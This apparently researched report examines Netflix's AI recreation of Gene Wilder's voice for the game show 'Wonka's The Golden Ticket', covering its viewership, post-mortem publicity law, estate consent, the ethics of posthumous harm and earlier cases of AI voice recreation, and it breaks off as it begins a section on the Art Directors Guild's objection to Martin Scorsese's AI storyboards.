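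Hours watched rose by a fifth in the second week, but the number of views fell because the finale made the series longer. The first week's figures cover only five days, Wednesday to Sunday, so average viewing fell from about 5.7 million hours a day to 4.9 million, despite the two new episodes. Over the two weeks, people watched 62.4 million hours, enough for almost eight million complete viewings.

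That audience is respectable but not outstanding. *Monster: The Lizzie Borden Story*, a drama in its second week, had 14.5 million views in the week that *Wonka's The Golden Ticket* arrived. *A Different World*, a new sitcom that entered the list the same week, started lower, with 4.2 million views, then rose to 5.1 million as *Wonka* slipped.

The series also seems to have started well in the United States. It entered the streaming originals chart compiled by Nielsen, a ratings company that measures audiences independently of Netflix, in third place behind *Lizzie Borden* and *Neagley*, according to Mitovich's *'Wonka's Golden Ticket,' 'A Different World' and 'Love Hypothesis' Hit Nielsen Streaming* (2026).

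A large audience tried the series despite the argument over the voice. The viewing figures don't show whether people liked the voice, because they count hours watched by fans and hours watched out of morbid curiosity in the same way. They also don't show whether the voice gained or lost viewers overall. To find out, Netflix would need to compare the series with a version that had a different narrator, and it didn't make one.

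Interest had faded by mid-October. In the week of 12 to 18 October, Netflix listed other titles in the top four places, and the third-placed show had 5.1 million views, more than *Wonka* got in either of its first two weeks.

In its weekly announcements, Netflix called the debut of *Wonka* "strong" but did not mention the recreated voice or quote any critics on the series, although it quoted critics' praise for *A Different World* and *East of Eden*. On 6 October it said that *A Different World* would have a second season but announced no renewal for *Wonka*. This is weak evidence about whether *Wonka* will be renewed, because the finale was less than a week old and Netflix often takes longer to decide.

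## Who has the legal right to license Gene Wilder's voice?

Gene Wilder's estate is almost certainly the only party that could license his voice, and Netflix says the estate agreed to the recreation. Whether the law required Netflix to get permission is less certain. Wilder lived in Connecticut, which has no statute on the use of a dead person's voice, and the state's highest court has never ruled on the question.

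### The voice, the film and the character

*Wonka's The Golden Ticket* draws on Wilder's voice, the 1971 film and the character of Willy Wonka, and a different party controls each.

| Material | Who controls it | What Netflix has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Wilder's voice | His estate, as far as the law protects a voice after death | The estate consented, on undisclosed terms |
| The 1971 film's footage, soundtrack and script | Warner Bros. | No licence mentioned in its viewer guide |
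| Willy Wonka, as Dahl wrote him | The Roald Dahl Story Company | Netflix has owned the company since 2021 |

The character posed little difficulty because Netflix already controlled it. In its viewer guide, Netflix describes the series as "based on" the novel but says only that it "pays tribute" to the film.

Warner Bros. has owned the film since 1977, when it bought out Quaker Oats, the food company that had financed it. Netflix would need a licence to reuse footage, the soundtrack or substantial parts of the script, and possibly to build sets that closely copy the film's designs. It isn't clear whether Netflix and Warner Bros. made any agreement. If engineers trained the voice clone on the soundtrack, they may have needed permission for that too, though courts are still working out when AI training requires a licence.

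A licence from Warner Bros. would not have covered Wilder's voice, because copyright protects a recording of someone speaking but not the voice itself. A federal appeals court applied this distinction when the rapper 50 Cent sued another rapper, Rick Ross, for using about 30 seconds of "In Da Club" on a free mixtape. Writing for the court in *Jackson v. Roberts*, Leval (2020) agreed that voices are not "works of authorship". But 50 Cent still lost, because his claim was really about the copying of a recording that his record label owned.

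By the same reasoning, Wilder's estate would have struggled to stop Netflix from playing old clips of Wonka under a licence from Warner Bros. New lines in a cloned voice are different, because they don't replay any part of the film.

Owning a character doesn't settle who can license the actor's voice either. In the 1990s George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who played two regulars in the sitcom *Cheers*, sued a company that had put robots resembling them in airport bars. The company had licensed the characters from Paramount, but a federal appeals court still let the actors take their claim to trial. Netflix similarly had the rights to Wonka but not to the actor who had played him.

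### Rights that outlive the performer

The estate's claim to Wilder's voice depends on the post-mortem right of publicity, which in some US states covers commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness after death. Federal law has no general equivalent. In states that recognise the right, it lasts from 10 to 100 years after death, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026).

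States differ partly because the right grew out of two ideas about why using someone's identity is wrong. One is that it invades their privacy. On that view, the harm is embarrassment or distress, which a dead person can't feel, so the claim should end at death. The other is that a famous identity is property, so the harm is financial and heirs can inherit the claim as they would a house.

California's supreme court ruled in 1979 that Bela Lugosi's family could not stop Universal Pictures from licensing his image as Dracula, because his right to exploit his likeness ended when he died. The state legislature then created an inheritable right, which took effect in 1985. New York had no such right until 2021.

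Some people think the right should end when the performer dies. Before New York changed its law, Frankfurt Kurnit's *In NY, When You Die, You Remain Really Most Sincerely Dead* argued that people who see the late Audrey Hepburn in a chocolate commercial don't believe she endorsed the chocolate. That is a good answer to the claim that the right protects consumers, but it doesn't address whether an advertiser should profit from Hepburn's fame without paying her family.

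Where the right is inheritable, performers can usually leave it to anyone they choose. Under California's default rule for those who don't, a surviving spouse inherits the whole right if there are no children or grandchildren, and half if there are. Consent has to come from people who together hold more than half, so a widow with exactly half could not license the voice alone.

It isn't publicly known how Wilder left his rights. After his death, LawNews.TV's *Gene Wilder's Typical Retirement a Rarity Among Celebs* noted that details of his estate plan were not readily available. The press coverage of the series doesn't mention anyone disputing Karen Wilder's authority to speak for the estate.

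### Why Wilder's home matters

Courts usually decide whether a dead person has a publicity right by the law of the person's domicile, which the Connecticut Probate Courts define as a "primary and permanent place of residence". Branch, Green and Hefter (2008) explain that this is why Joe DiMaggio's rights survived, while a court declined to go on protecting those of his former wife, Marilyn Monroe. She had died in Los Angeles, but her executors had told the tax authorities that she was domiciled in New York, which then had no post-mortem publicity right.

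Wilder's domicile looks much simpler to establish than Monroe's. His nephew announced that he had died "at his home in Stamford Connecticut" (*Statement of Gene Wilder's nephew Jordan Walker-Pearlman*), and Daily Voice quoted the governor calling him "a longtime CT resident". According to The Wealth Advisor's *Gene Wilder's Private End Proves Even Wealthy Stars Can Retire*, he bought a house in Stamford with his third wife, Gilda Radner, and later lived there with Karen Wilder through a long retirement. A tax or probate filing that named another state could complicate this, as it did for Monroe, but there is no sign of one.

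Estates find it hard to use a more generous law from another state. When the trustees of Princess Diana's memorial fund sued a California-based business over unlicensed memorabilia, the court applied the law of Britain, where she had lived. Heller explains that Britain had no similar post-mortem right, so the trustees could not use California's.

A few states have written their statutes to avoid this result. Indiana's applies to acts in Indiana no matter where the person lived, and its protection lasts for 100 years, but it has long exempted television programmes.

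### Connecticut's unsettled law

Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Connecticut* lists the state's post-mortem right of publicity as "unclear". The best precedent for Wilder's estate is a case about two puppets that Jim Henson, the creator of the Muppets, made for a coffee company's advertisements in the 1950s. After Henson died, a later owner of the coffee business and its licensing agent used his name and photographs to market the puppets. Both sides agreed that Connecticut law applied because Henson had been a resident of the state.

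In refusing to dismiss the claim in *Jim Henson Productions, Inc. v. John T. Brady & Associates, Inc.* (1994), federal judge Preska predicted that Connecticut's highest court would recognise a right of publicity and let heirs inherit it. Most courts that had considered the question had allowed inheritance. Preska also adopted the reasons a Tennessee court had given in a case about Elvis Presley, including that celebrities expect to leave something valuable to their families and that a licence bought during a star's lifetime would lose much of its value if anyone could use the star's image after death.

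In the 50 Cent case, Leval inferred the probable scope of Connecticut's right from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that treats the use of someone's name or likeness as a kind of invasion of privacy. Right of Publicity Roadmap suggests that such a right might not survive death. However, while the Restatement generally lets only living people sue for invasion of privacy, it makes an exception for the use of a name or likeness. The court had no reason to consider inheritance because 50 Cent was alive.

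The Restatement's test would probably also help Wilder's estate. It requires the defendant to have taken advantage of the person's reputation or prestige, but not necessarily in an advertisement. Leval doubted that crediting 50 Cent on a track list met this test. Netflix announced Wilder's voice as a feature of the series, which is a much clearer attempt to benefit from his fame.

In a more recent Connecticut case, a federal court let a post-mortem claim over the explorer Jacques Cousteau go ahead, according to Frantz Ward's *What's In a Name?* (2020). But Loeb & Loeb's *The Cousteau Society v. Cousteau* (2020) reports that the publicity claim relied on French law, so the case is of little use for understanding Connecticut's own law.

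Connecticut has since passed a law against fake voices used for fraud. *An Act Establishing the Crime of Digital Defrauding* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) makes it a crime to create and spread a forged recording "with intent to cause financial injury". The law took effect on 1 October 2026, the day after Netflix released the finale.

### California's law on digital replicas

California's post-mortem law, section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, originally covered merchandise and advertising. It exempted films, television programmes and other creative works, so a studio could put a convincing copy of a dead actor in a drama without asking the heirs.

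California's *AB 1836* (2024) closed most of that gap. Anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a dead person's digital replica in a film, series or sound recording "without prior consent" now owes the rights holder $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. The right lasts 70 years after death, which would be until 2086 for Wilder. Heirs have to register their claim with the state and can't recover damages for anything that happened before they registered.

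The law defines a digital replica as a "computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is "readily identifiable" as the person's voice or likeness. Gizmodo's writer thought the voice in the trailer barely sounded like Wilder, but Netflix would have had trouble using that as a defence because it had publicly identified the voice as his.

There are exceptions for news, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting uses. A documentary or biographical film can also depict people as themselves, provided it doesn't give the false impression that they took part in the recording. None of these exceptions fits the Netflix series well. The games parody American game shows, but the voice doesn't parody Wilder, and the series presents him as Wonka rather than as himself.

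California's law may not protect Wilder at all. It doesn't require the dead person to have lived in California, and it covers acts "occurring directly in this state", which should include streaming a series to Californians. But an earlier version contained the same phrase, and the judges in the Diana case did not think it gave rights to people who had lived elsewhere. A court that followed them would apply Connecticut law to Wilder's estate.

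That part of the statute also limits liability to uses in products, services and advertising, wording left over from before AB 1836. Netflix could have argued that this wording excludes a replica in a television series, although that reading would make the new rule almost useless.

### New York's law and its 2025 amendment

New York's section 50-f wouldn't help Wilder's estate, because it protects only performers "domiciled in this state at the time of death" (Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*). The law has recently become much stronger for performers who meet that requirement.

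Until December 2025, New York's rule on digital replicas in films and television covered only replicas used as fictional characters in scripted works, which might have excluded a reality competition. It also applied only if the public was likely to think the replica was authorised. A producer could avoid liability by stating clearly in the credits, and in any advertisement containing the replica, that the rights holder had not authorised it.

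The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed these limits. The rule now covers any audiovisual work or sound recording if the person using the replica knew that it was a replica and that the rights holder had not authorised it. The amendment took effect when the governor signed it on 11 December 2025, according to MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025).

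| | Connecticut | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the post-mortem right | A federal judge's prediction | Civil Code section 3344.1 | Civil Rights Law section 50-f |
| Minimum damages for an unauthorised replica | None set | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Duration after death | Unsettled | 70 years | 40 years |
| Does it protect Wilder's voice? | Probably | Doubtful | No |

New York's minimum damages are lower than California's, but its law lets the rights holder claim the profits from the replica and seek punitive damages. California's rule on replicas in films and recordings mentions neither.

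### What the NO FAKES Act would change

A bill in Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would create a national right to control digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Those who make or distribute an unauthorised replica could be liable (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). In a case like Wilder's, that could include both Netflix and the company that generated the voice.

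Senator Chris Coons introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, less than two weeks before Netflix announced the recreated voice. The committee's approval, the latest reported step, cleared the way for a full Senate vote, according to RBR's *Judiciary Committee OKs ‘NO FAKES Act’* (2026). Representatives María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean have introduced a House version.

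Although the vote was unanimous, Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised concerns about free speech. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, pointed to the duties the bill would place on online platforms.

A federal right could spare families from arguing over domicile, but it might not last as long as California's. Under the 2025 version of the bill, heirs would have held the right for ten years after a death and could have renewed it, up to a limit of 70 years, if they were still publicly using the voice or likeness. Wilder died in August 2016, so the first ten years would have ended the month before the series premiered. His estate would have needed to renew the right, and licensing the voice to Netflix might have counted as public use.

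### Could Netflix have gone ahead without the estate?

Netflix would have had a reasonable defence but would have been taking a real risk. To win under Connecticut law, the estate would have had to show that Wilder's right survived his death and covered an entertainment series, and to overcome a free-speech defence.

The federal appeals court that covers Connecticut protects the use of a celebrity's name in a creative work unless it is "wholly unrelated" to the work or simply a disguised advertisement. The court rejected Ginger Rogers's complaint about a Federico Fellini film called *Ginger and Fred*. Netflix could have argued that Wilder's voice was plainly relevant to a show about Wonka. The estate's best reply would have been that Fellini only referred to Rogers, whereas Netflix was using Wilder's voice to create a new performance, and performing was what Wilder had been paid for.

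The estate could also have sued for false endorsement under federal trademark law, which doesn't depend on whether a state recognizes publicity rights after death. The Cousteau Society made a similar claim alongside its publicity claim. Netflix could have weakened the estate's claim with a clear notice that the estate was not involved, but that would have looked bad in a series it was promoting as a tribute.

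The damages might have been modest for Netflix. Courts often base actual damages on the fee the owner would have charged, and California's $10,000 minimum is tiny next to a $3 million prize. A court order to remove the voice would have been far more disruptive, because the voice guides the contestants through all nine episodes. Paying for a licence was therefore the sensible choice, even if Netflix's lawyers thought they could win. The estate's consent does not settle whether the recreation was morally right, and union contracts may impose further conditions.

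### Could Netflix have hired an impressionist?

Two cases might suggest that a human impression would have been just as risky. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance?" in a car commercial. She refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

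Tom Waits won a similar case in 1992 against Frito-Lay, which had used an imitation of his voice to advertise Doritos. Waits had a publicly stated policy of not doing commercials. The appeals court upheld more than $2 million in damages, most of it punitive.

Midler and Waits were both alive, and both imitations were used to sell products that had nothing to do with them. Midler had to rely on judge-made law because the court read "voice" in California's statute for living people to mean a person's actual voice, not an imitation. That judge-made right ends at death, as Lugosi's family found, so Wilder's estate would have had little chance with a Midler-style claim in California. No reported Connecticut decision seems to have tested such a claim for a dead performer.

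The newer laws on digital replicas don't fill this gap, because they apply only to "computer-generated" voices. New York's definition explicitly excluded recordings that merely imitate someone until a 2025 amendment deleted that exclusion, but an ordinary human impression still isn't computer-generated.

Hiring a human impressionist, as some critics suggested, would therefore have been much safer legally. Netflix already had the rights to the character, and actors have long borrowed from earlier performances of a part. The company would still have had to avoid implying that Wilder's family had endorsed the show.

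Speech-to-speech conversion of the impressionist's performance would have removed most of this advantage, because the result could count as a digital replica of Wilder.

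## Is an estate's consent enough?

An estate's consent settles who may sign the contract, but it is less conclusive about what the dead performer would have wanted. Karen Wilder probably knew her husband's tastes better than anyone else alive, yet she didn't say in her June statement how he would have felt about the series.

### Arguments for the recreation

Relatives are the obvious people to ask for consent. Karen Wilder was married to Gene Wilder for many years and has more reason than Netflix to protect his memory. Den of Geek reprinted a post by a supporter of the recreation who thought her approval was enough because "He loved his wife."

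When a patient can't communicate, doctors similarly ask the family what the patient would have chosen, rather than what the family would like. This standard is known as substituted judgment. The family needs some evidence to answer, such as a past remark or a lifelong habit. Wilder died before convincing voice clones were widely available, so his widow may have had to infer his view of them from his feelings about other things.

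Dahl's widow, Felicity, also spoke for her dead husband about an earlier Wonka film, Tim Burton's 2005 adaptation of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, starring Johnny Depp. After a private screening she said "He would have loved it", according to an NZ Herald article from that year. She had some grounds for saying so, since Dahl was reportedly disappointed with the 1971 film and his estate thought Burton's was closer to the book. But nobody could check her claim, and the estate had approved the director, the screenplay and the lead actor. Wilder later called the film an insult, though he may not have known that Dahl's family had approved it.

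Another argument that an estate's consent is enough is that heirs routinely license old films and photographs, mostly without protest. The comparison is limited because the actor in an old film chose the part and gave the performance, while a licence for a voice clone covers performances that don't exist yet. Heirs also often authorise sequels to a dead novelist's books, which are a closer match. But a sequel usually has the new writer's name on the cover, whereas Netflix has not named anyone as the performer of Wonka's new lines.

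Netflix also disclosed the recreation and presented it as a tribute. Disclosure helps keep viewers from mistaking the voice for an old recording, but it doesn't benefit Wilder. His widow seems sincere about the tribute, since she lent the production her own recordings. But people can sincerely honour someone in a way that person would have hated, and this tribute is also a commercial series.

### Arguments against it

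The most common objection is that Wilder never agreed. Boyd quotes a viewer who asked at what point preserving a legacy becomes "speaking for a dead person who never gave consent". But Wilder never refused either, and nobody could have asked him. American law usually lets relatives authorise organ donation when a dead adult left no instructions, and that decision is far more intimate than licensing a voice. Organ donation saves lives, though, while Netflix had other ways to narrate a game show, so it had less excuse for going ahead without knowing what Wilder wanted.

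Accepting a fee isn't a sign of bad faith, though some critics suspect the heirs of acting for money. Many performers hope their work will support their families after they die. But payment makes a relative a less reliable witness to what the dead person wanted.

The complaint that Netflix used Wilder's voice for lines he never spoke is weaker than it sounds, because actors speak other people's lines for a living, and no sensible viewer will think Wonka's threats to contestants are Wilder's own opinions. A voice clone that endorsed a politician or gave a fake interview would be much worse.

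But Wilder also contributed ideas to his performances. In *Gene Wilder's Last Big Interview* (The Daily Beast, 2016), he recalls asking to make Wonka's first entrance with a cane, get it stuck between the bricks, then fall and roll. He told the director that from then on "no one will know if I'm lying or telling the truth." In a telephone interview printed in full in *Gene Wilder* (LaGambina, 2019), he also recalls improvising with Richard Pryor on *Silver Streak*. On their first day of filming, Pryor said something that wasn't in the script, Wilder improvised a reply, and they worked their way back to the written lines. A clone can't contribute ideas like these. The better objection is therefore that Netflix presents a performance as Wilder's Wonka when he made none of the choices in it.

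A final objection is that a living actor could have had the part. No particular actor was entitled to it, and someone may have been paid to perform the lines if the production used speech-to-speech conversion. But Karen Wilder's consent doesn't address this objection, because she can speak only for her husband, not for the performers who might have lost work.

### What Wilder said about remakes

Ring contrasts Wilder's dislike of remakes with the Netflix series, writing that in a 2005 interview with The Guardian, Wilder called Burton's film "an insult" and said it was "all about money". Ring combines two statements that Wilder made eight years apart and probably names the wrong newspaper.

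The remark about money does date from 2005, before Burton's film came out. HuffPost also credited it to The Guardian, but The A.V. Club's *Gene Wilder still thinks Tim Burton's Charlie And The Chocolate Factory is* credits the Telegraph. The link in Ring's own article goes to the Telegraph's "Why would they remake Willy Wonka?", so the Telegraph is almost certainly the source.

Wilder made the "insult" remark in June 2013, on stage at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York. The venue's notice, *Gene Wilder on Willy Wonka Remake, Young Frankenstein, Mel Brooks, And More* (2013), mentions his "disdain" for the remake. TheWrap's *Gene Wilder Says 'Charlie & the Chocolate Factory' Is 'an Insult'* reports that he blamed the studio, Warner Bros., and said he didn't care for Burton as a director.

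| Date | Where he spoke | What he said about Burton's film |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2005 | Telephone interview for Filter, a music magazine | He expected it to have no relation to his own film and had no interest in seeing it |
| 2005, before its release | Interview, almost certainly with the Telegraph | He saw no reason for a remake except money |
| 2007 | An interview | Clips of Depp had put him off, and he didn't want to be disappointed in an actor he liked |
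| June 2013 | 92nd Street Y, New York | It was an insult |

The short quotation that circulates today also leaves out Wilder's qualifications. CinemaBlend's *Gene's Not Wild About Wonka*, written before the film opened, quotes him as saying that he liked Depp and didn't know how it would turn out. A longer version, in an NZ Herald article published after his death, includes the consolation that "Willy Wonka's name isn't in the title," but Wonka's name is in the title of Netflix's series, *Wonka's The Golden Ticket*.

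None of these remarks is about AI or about his own voice, and a reality competition isn't a remake. Wilder cared about that distinction. When LaGambina asked about the new film of *The Producers*, in which he had starred in 1968, he didn't object, because "that's not remaking The Producers, that's making it into a musical." A game show is even further from the original. He also objected to Burton's film partly because it replaced him, whereas Netflix insisted on using his voice.

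His complaint about motive applies more easily here. He told LaGambina that studios were asking how much a film would earn before they had finished casting it, and that this had "nothing to do with art". Netflix bought the Dahl catalogue to make money from it, and a fan could reasonably guess that Wilder would have said the same about a Wonka game show.

Wilder's comments about choosing parts are probably better evidence than his comments about remakes. He described turning down some good scripts because he was wrong for the part, and other offers because "the script is junk". In 2013 he said he would still be happy to do something really good if he thought he would be good for it. So he hadn't ruled out acting again, but he wanted to judge each offer himself, and his estate made that judgment for him with *Wonka's The Golden Ticket*.

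Wilder had reservations even about the film that the series celebrates. The Library of Congress (2021) quotes him as saying that it "could have been a great picture" with another director. All this gives some reason to doubt that he would have said yes to Netflix, though it is far from a refusal.

### Can anyone wrong the dead?

The objection that Netflix wronged Wilder assumes that a person can be wronged after death. The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave the classic reason for doubting it. While we exist, he wrote, death is not present, and when death is present, we no longer exist. His followers turn this into an argument about harm:

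1. An event can harm a person only if there is someone for it to harm when it happens.
2. A dead person no longer exists.
3. So nothing that happens after a person's death can harm that person.

On this view the clone can't harm Wilder, because he can't hear it, feel embarrassed by it or miss a fee. Someone who believes in an afterlife will reject the second step, but philosophers on both sides of the debate usually grant it.

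The American philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the first step in *Harm to Others* (1984). He defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, which the person doesn't have to feel for it to count. If colleagues ruin someone's reputation, they harm that person even if the victim never finds out. People also have interests that reach beyond their lives, such as wanting their children to do well or a private letter to stay private. Feinberg argued that other people can defeat those interests after the person has died.

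That leaves the problem of who suffers the harm, since a corpse has no interests. In "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), George Pitcher argued that the victim is the living person who once had the interest, and Feinberg adopted this solution. Pitcher thought it didn't require a later event to change the past. His example was Ronald Reagan, then president. If the world blew up during the next presidency, it would be true even during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The explosion would make that description true without changing anything in Reagan's day. In the same way, if Wilder cared about choosing his own performances, a clone made in 2026 could make it true that Wilder in 2005 had a wish that others would one day override.

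An Epicurean can accept the example but deny that it shows that the dead can be harmed, because being the last president but one doesn't make Reagan's life any worse. Later events can change which descriptions fit a person, but showing that they can change how well the person's life went takes a further argument. James Stacey Taylor defended the Epicurean side at length in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012). Epicureans can still explain why people keep promises to the dead. The living want to know that others will respect their wishes after they die. Actors alive today have that reason to care how Netflix treats Wilder.

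Feinberg and Pitcher's account fits better with how most people think. Someone who burns a dead friend's manuscript after promising to publish it seems to have wronged the friend, not just worried other writers. But even if their account is right, critics who say Netflix wronged Wilder would still need to show that he had an interest in controlling this kind of performance and that the series set it back. If he wanted his Wonka to reach new generations of children, the recreation may instead have served one of his interests. Its implications for his case depend almost entirely on evidence about him, though that evidence can't settle whether the account is correct.

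### Asking people while they are alive

Scholars of "digital resurrection", the use of software to imitate a dead person, mostly try to avoid this guesswork by getting an answer in advance. Much of their work concerns chatbots that imitate dead relatives for the bereaved, so not all of it applies to actors.

In 2018, Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi proposed that companies treat the data people leave behind somewhat as museums treat human remains, as having a dignity of its own and not simply as a source of profit. In 2023, Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey suggested that people could put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska added in 2024 that the people who will interact with a recreation should also consent, and that companies need a respectful way to retire one. That last point applies to Wilder because neither Netflix nor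 the estate has said when the right to use his voice ends.

Some performers have left instructions. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death. Few actors of Wilder's generation did anything similar, and a broad clause about future technology in an old contract would be poor evidence that the actor had voice cloning in mind. Useful consent would specify the kind of work, how long the licence lasts and who can refuse a script.

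Rules like these can't help with performers who died before anyone thought to ask them. For those performers, a sensible test would be whether the estate can point to something the person said or did that supports the particular use. Karen Wilder may be able to, but she hasn't done so publicly.

### Earlier recreations

Producers had recreated the voices of several well-known people before Wilder's, with very different results.

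**Anthony Bourdain.** The documentary *Roadrunner* (2021) is about Bourdain, a chef and television presenter who killed himself in 2018. Its director, Morgan Neville, used an AI clone of Bourdain's voice to read a few passages that existed only in writing, including a private email to a friend. The film didn't tell viewers, but Neville revealed it in interviews around the release and said that Bourdain's widow and his literary executor had thought Bourdain would have been "cool with that". The widow, Ottavia Busia, who had separated from Bourdain before his death, publicly denied having said so. Many critics and viewers were furious, although the words were Bourdain's own and the clone spoke for less than a minute.

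Netflix's *The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022) used a voice clone for far longer, to read from the diaries Warhol had dictated over the telephone. The actor Bill Irwin also performed the lines, and the production combined his delivery with the synthetic voice. The Andy Warhol Foundation gave permission, and an on-screen notice disclosed the clone to viewers. There was little protest, and the series received Emmy nominations.

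Miłogost Reczek, a Polish voice actor who played a doctor in the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, died in 2021. For a 2023 expansion, the developer CD Projekt considered recasting the part and rerecording his old lines, but instead hired another actor to perform the new lines and used software to convert them into Reczek's voice, according to *The voice actor for a popular video game died* (Schreier, 2023). The company said that his sons "were very supportive". The news caused some debate but far less anger than the Bourdain case.

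Gabby Petito was a 22-year-old travel vlogger whose fiancé killed her in 2021. Netflix's *American Murder: Gabby Petito* (2025) used an AI clone of her voice to read her journal and text messages, again with a notice on screen. An executive producer said the filmmakers had obtained her family's blessing and reproduced her words exactly. Gizmodo's *Netflix in Trouble After Using AI* reported that viewers called the result disrespectful and deeply uncomfortable. Its writer conceded that voice actors often read the words of historical figures, but found an artificial voice much creepier when the subject was a recent murder victim.

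Throat cancer and a tracheotomy damaged Val Kilmer's voice. In 2021 he worked with the London company Sonantic on a voice clone that imitated his old recordings, and said it had "masterfully restored my voice". Many people believe he used the clone in *Top Gun: Maverick*, but Paramount denied that the production used AI (Taylor, 2022, *How AI 'masterfully restored' Top Gun star Val Kilmer's voice*).

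A major new case in 2026 also involves Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. Years earlier he had accepted the part of a priest in the historical film *As Deep as the Grave*, but he was too ill to shoot it. The production company is now using generative AI to put him in the film. His estate approved, was paid and supplied material, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026).

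It is less clear whether Kilmer agreed to an AI performance. The Journal's *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* reports the producers' account that he had signed on to perform in the film. FOX 13 Seattle's *AI-generated Val Kilmer to posthumously star in new movie* quotes his daughter Mercedes saying that he viewed new technologies "with optimism". In a television interview, she said he had pursued the project to "set precedent" for actors to control their likenesses and be paid properly for them, according to Financial Radars' *Val Kilmer Wanted to Set 'Historic Precedent' With AI* (2026).

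JoBlo's *Val Kilmer's daughter defends using AI to resurrect him* noted in the spring that some people still wanted the part recast. The company released a three-minute clip in early December. Outlaw's *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some* (2026) says in its headline that others called it "soulless". The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) described a "hollow mimic" and noted that the digital Kilmer is noticeably younger than the actor was when he died. The film is due in 2027.

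| Recreation | Who agreed | How people learned of it | Words spoken | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdain, 2021 | Disputed | Interviews around the release | His own writing | Hostile |
| Kilmer's voice, 2021 | Kilmer | Announcement | Whatever he chose | Warm |
| Warhol, 2022 | His foundation | Notice on screen | His own diaries | Mostly favourable |
| Reczek, 2023 | His family | Company statement after release | New script | Mild |
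| Petito, 2025 | Her family | Notice on screen | Her own journal and texts | Hostile |
| Wilder, 2026 | His estate | Press release and notice on screen | New script | Mostly hostile |
| Kilmer's film, 2026 | His estate; Kilmer had accepted the part | Announcement before release | New script | Divided |

### Why some recreations caused less anger

Permission from an estate or family can't explain the differences in reaction, because the Petito and Wilder recreations had it and still drew anger. Using the person's real words doesn't explain them either, since both Bourdain's and Petito's words were authentic. Secrecy clearly made the reaction to *Roadrunner* worse, but the Petito series drew anger even though its makers were open about the recreation.

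The most useful comparison is between Netflix's documentary series on Warhol and Petito. In both, a voice clone reads the subject's diary, with permission and a notice on screen. But Warhol had told an interviewer in 1963 that he wanted to be a machine, and his diaries had been on sale since 1989. Petito, a young woman, had kept a private journal and had no chance to decide what would happen to it. It was easy to believe that Warhol would have enjoyed his clone, but much harder to believe that Petito would have.

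Most of the other cases fit the explanation that people object less when a recreation continues something the person chose. Kilmer wanted his voice back. Reczek had already played the doctor, and the new lines were for the same game. Bourdain, however, had sent his email to one friend. Wilder falls somewhere in between, because he chose to play Wonka but had no say in the character's use as a game-show narrator. His complaints about the remake were also easy to find.

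Kilmer's film fits less well, because many people dislike the result even though he chose the part and his daughter says he wanted to set an example. Michael Caine's audiobook of *The Odyssey* is a harder case still. *Una IA clona la voz de Michael Caine para un audiolibro* (Vázquez, 2026) reports that it drew criticism even though Caine had consented himself.

Timing may account for much of this. The three recreations that people accepted most readily date from 2021 to 2023, and every case from 2025 or 2026 met substantial criticism. Actors and writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and the public has since heard far more about what the technology might do to their jobs. The cases also differ in prominence. Reczek's cloned voice is only in the Polish version of one game, while Netflix put Wilder's in a trailer for a worldwide audience. There are too few cases to separate the effects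 of timing and prominence.

In a study published in 2024, the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki gave a little over 200 Americans a story about a young woman who dies in a car accident and whose friends could have a company recreate her digitally. Some participants read that she had consented to this while alive, and others that she had objected. About 58% found the recreation acceptable if she had consented, compared with about 3% if she had objected. The person's own wishes therefore seem to matter a great deal, though about four in ten participants did not approve even with her consent. The experiment concerned a private recreation, not a television series, and Wilder's case fits neither version of the story because he left no known instruction either way.

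## What did the Art Directors Guild object to, and does AI take its members' work?

The Art Directors Guild objected to Martin Scorsese's AI storyboards, accusing him of handing its members' work to a machine, promoting software built on stolen art and betraying the way people make films together. Because these artists are alive and have a union, nobody had to guess their wishes, as Gene Wilder's family may have had to guess his. Guild members have lost a great deal of work since 2022, probably mostly because American film and television production has fallen. AI's share of the loss is much harder to measure.

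### The video

Black Forest Labs released the video on 2 June 2026. The company has about 70 employees and is based in Freiburg, Germany. Its technology powers image features at Adobe, Canva, Microsoft and Meta, and investors last valued it at $3.25 billion, according to *Martin Scorsese becomes the latest — and most unlikely — Hollywood voice for AI* (2026).

The video takes place in Scorsese's New York office. PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs* (2026) describes him giving instructions for a wintry Eastern European town he has imagined. The company's staff type the prompts, the written descriptions that the software turns into pictures. No Film School's *Martin Scorsese Embraces AI?* identifies the model as FLUX.2. According to *Oscar Directors*, Scorsese also talks about staging the nightclub shot in *Goodfellas*, in which the camera follows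 a gangster through the Copacabana.

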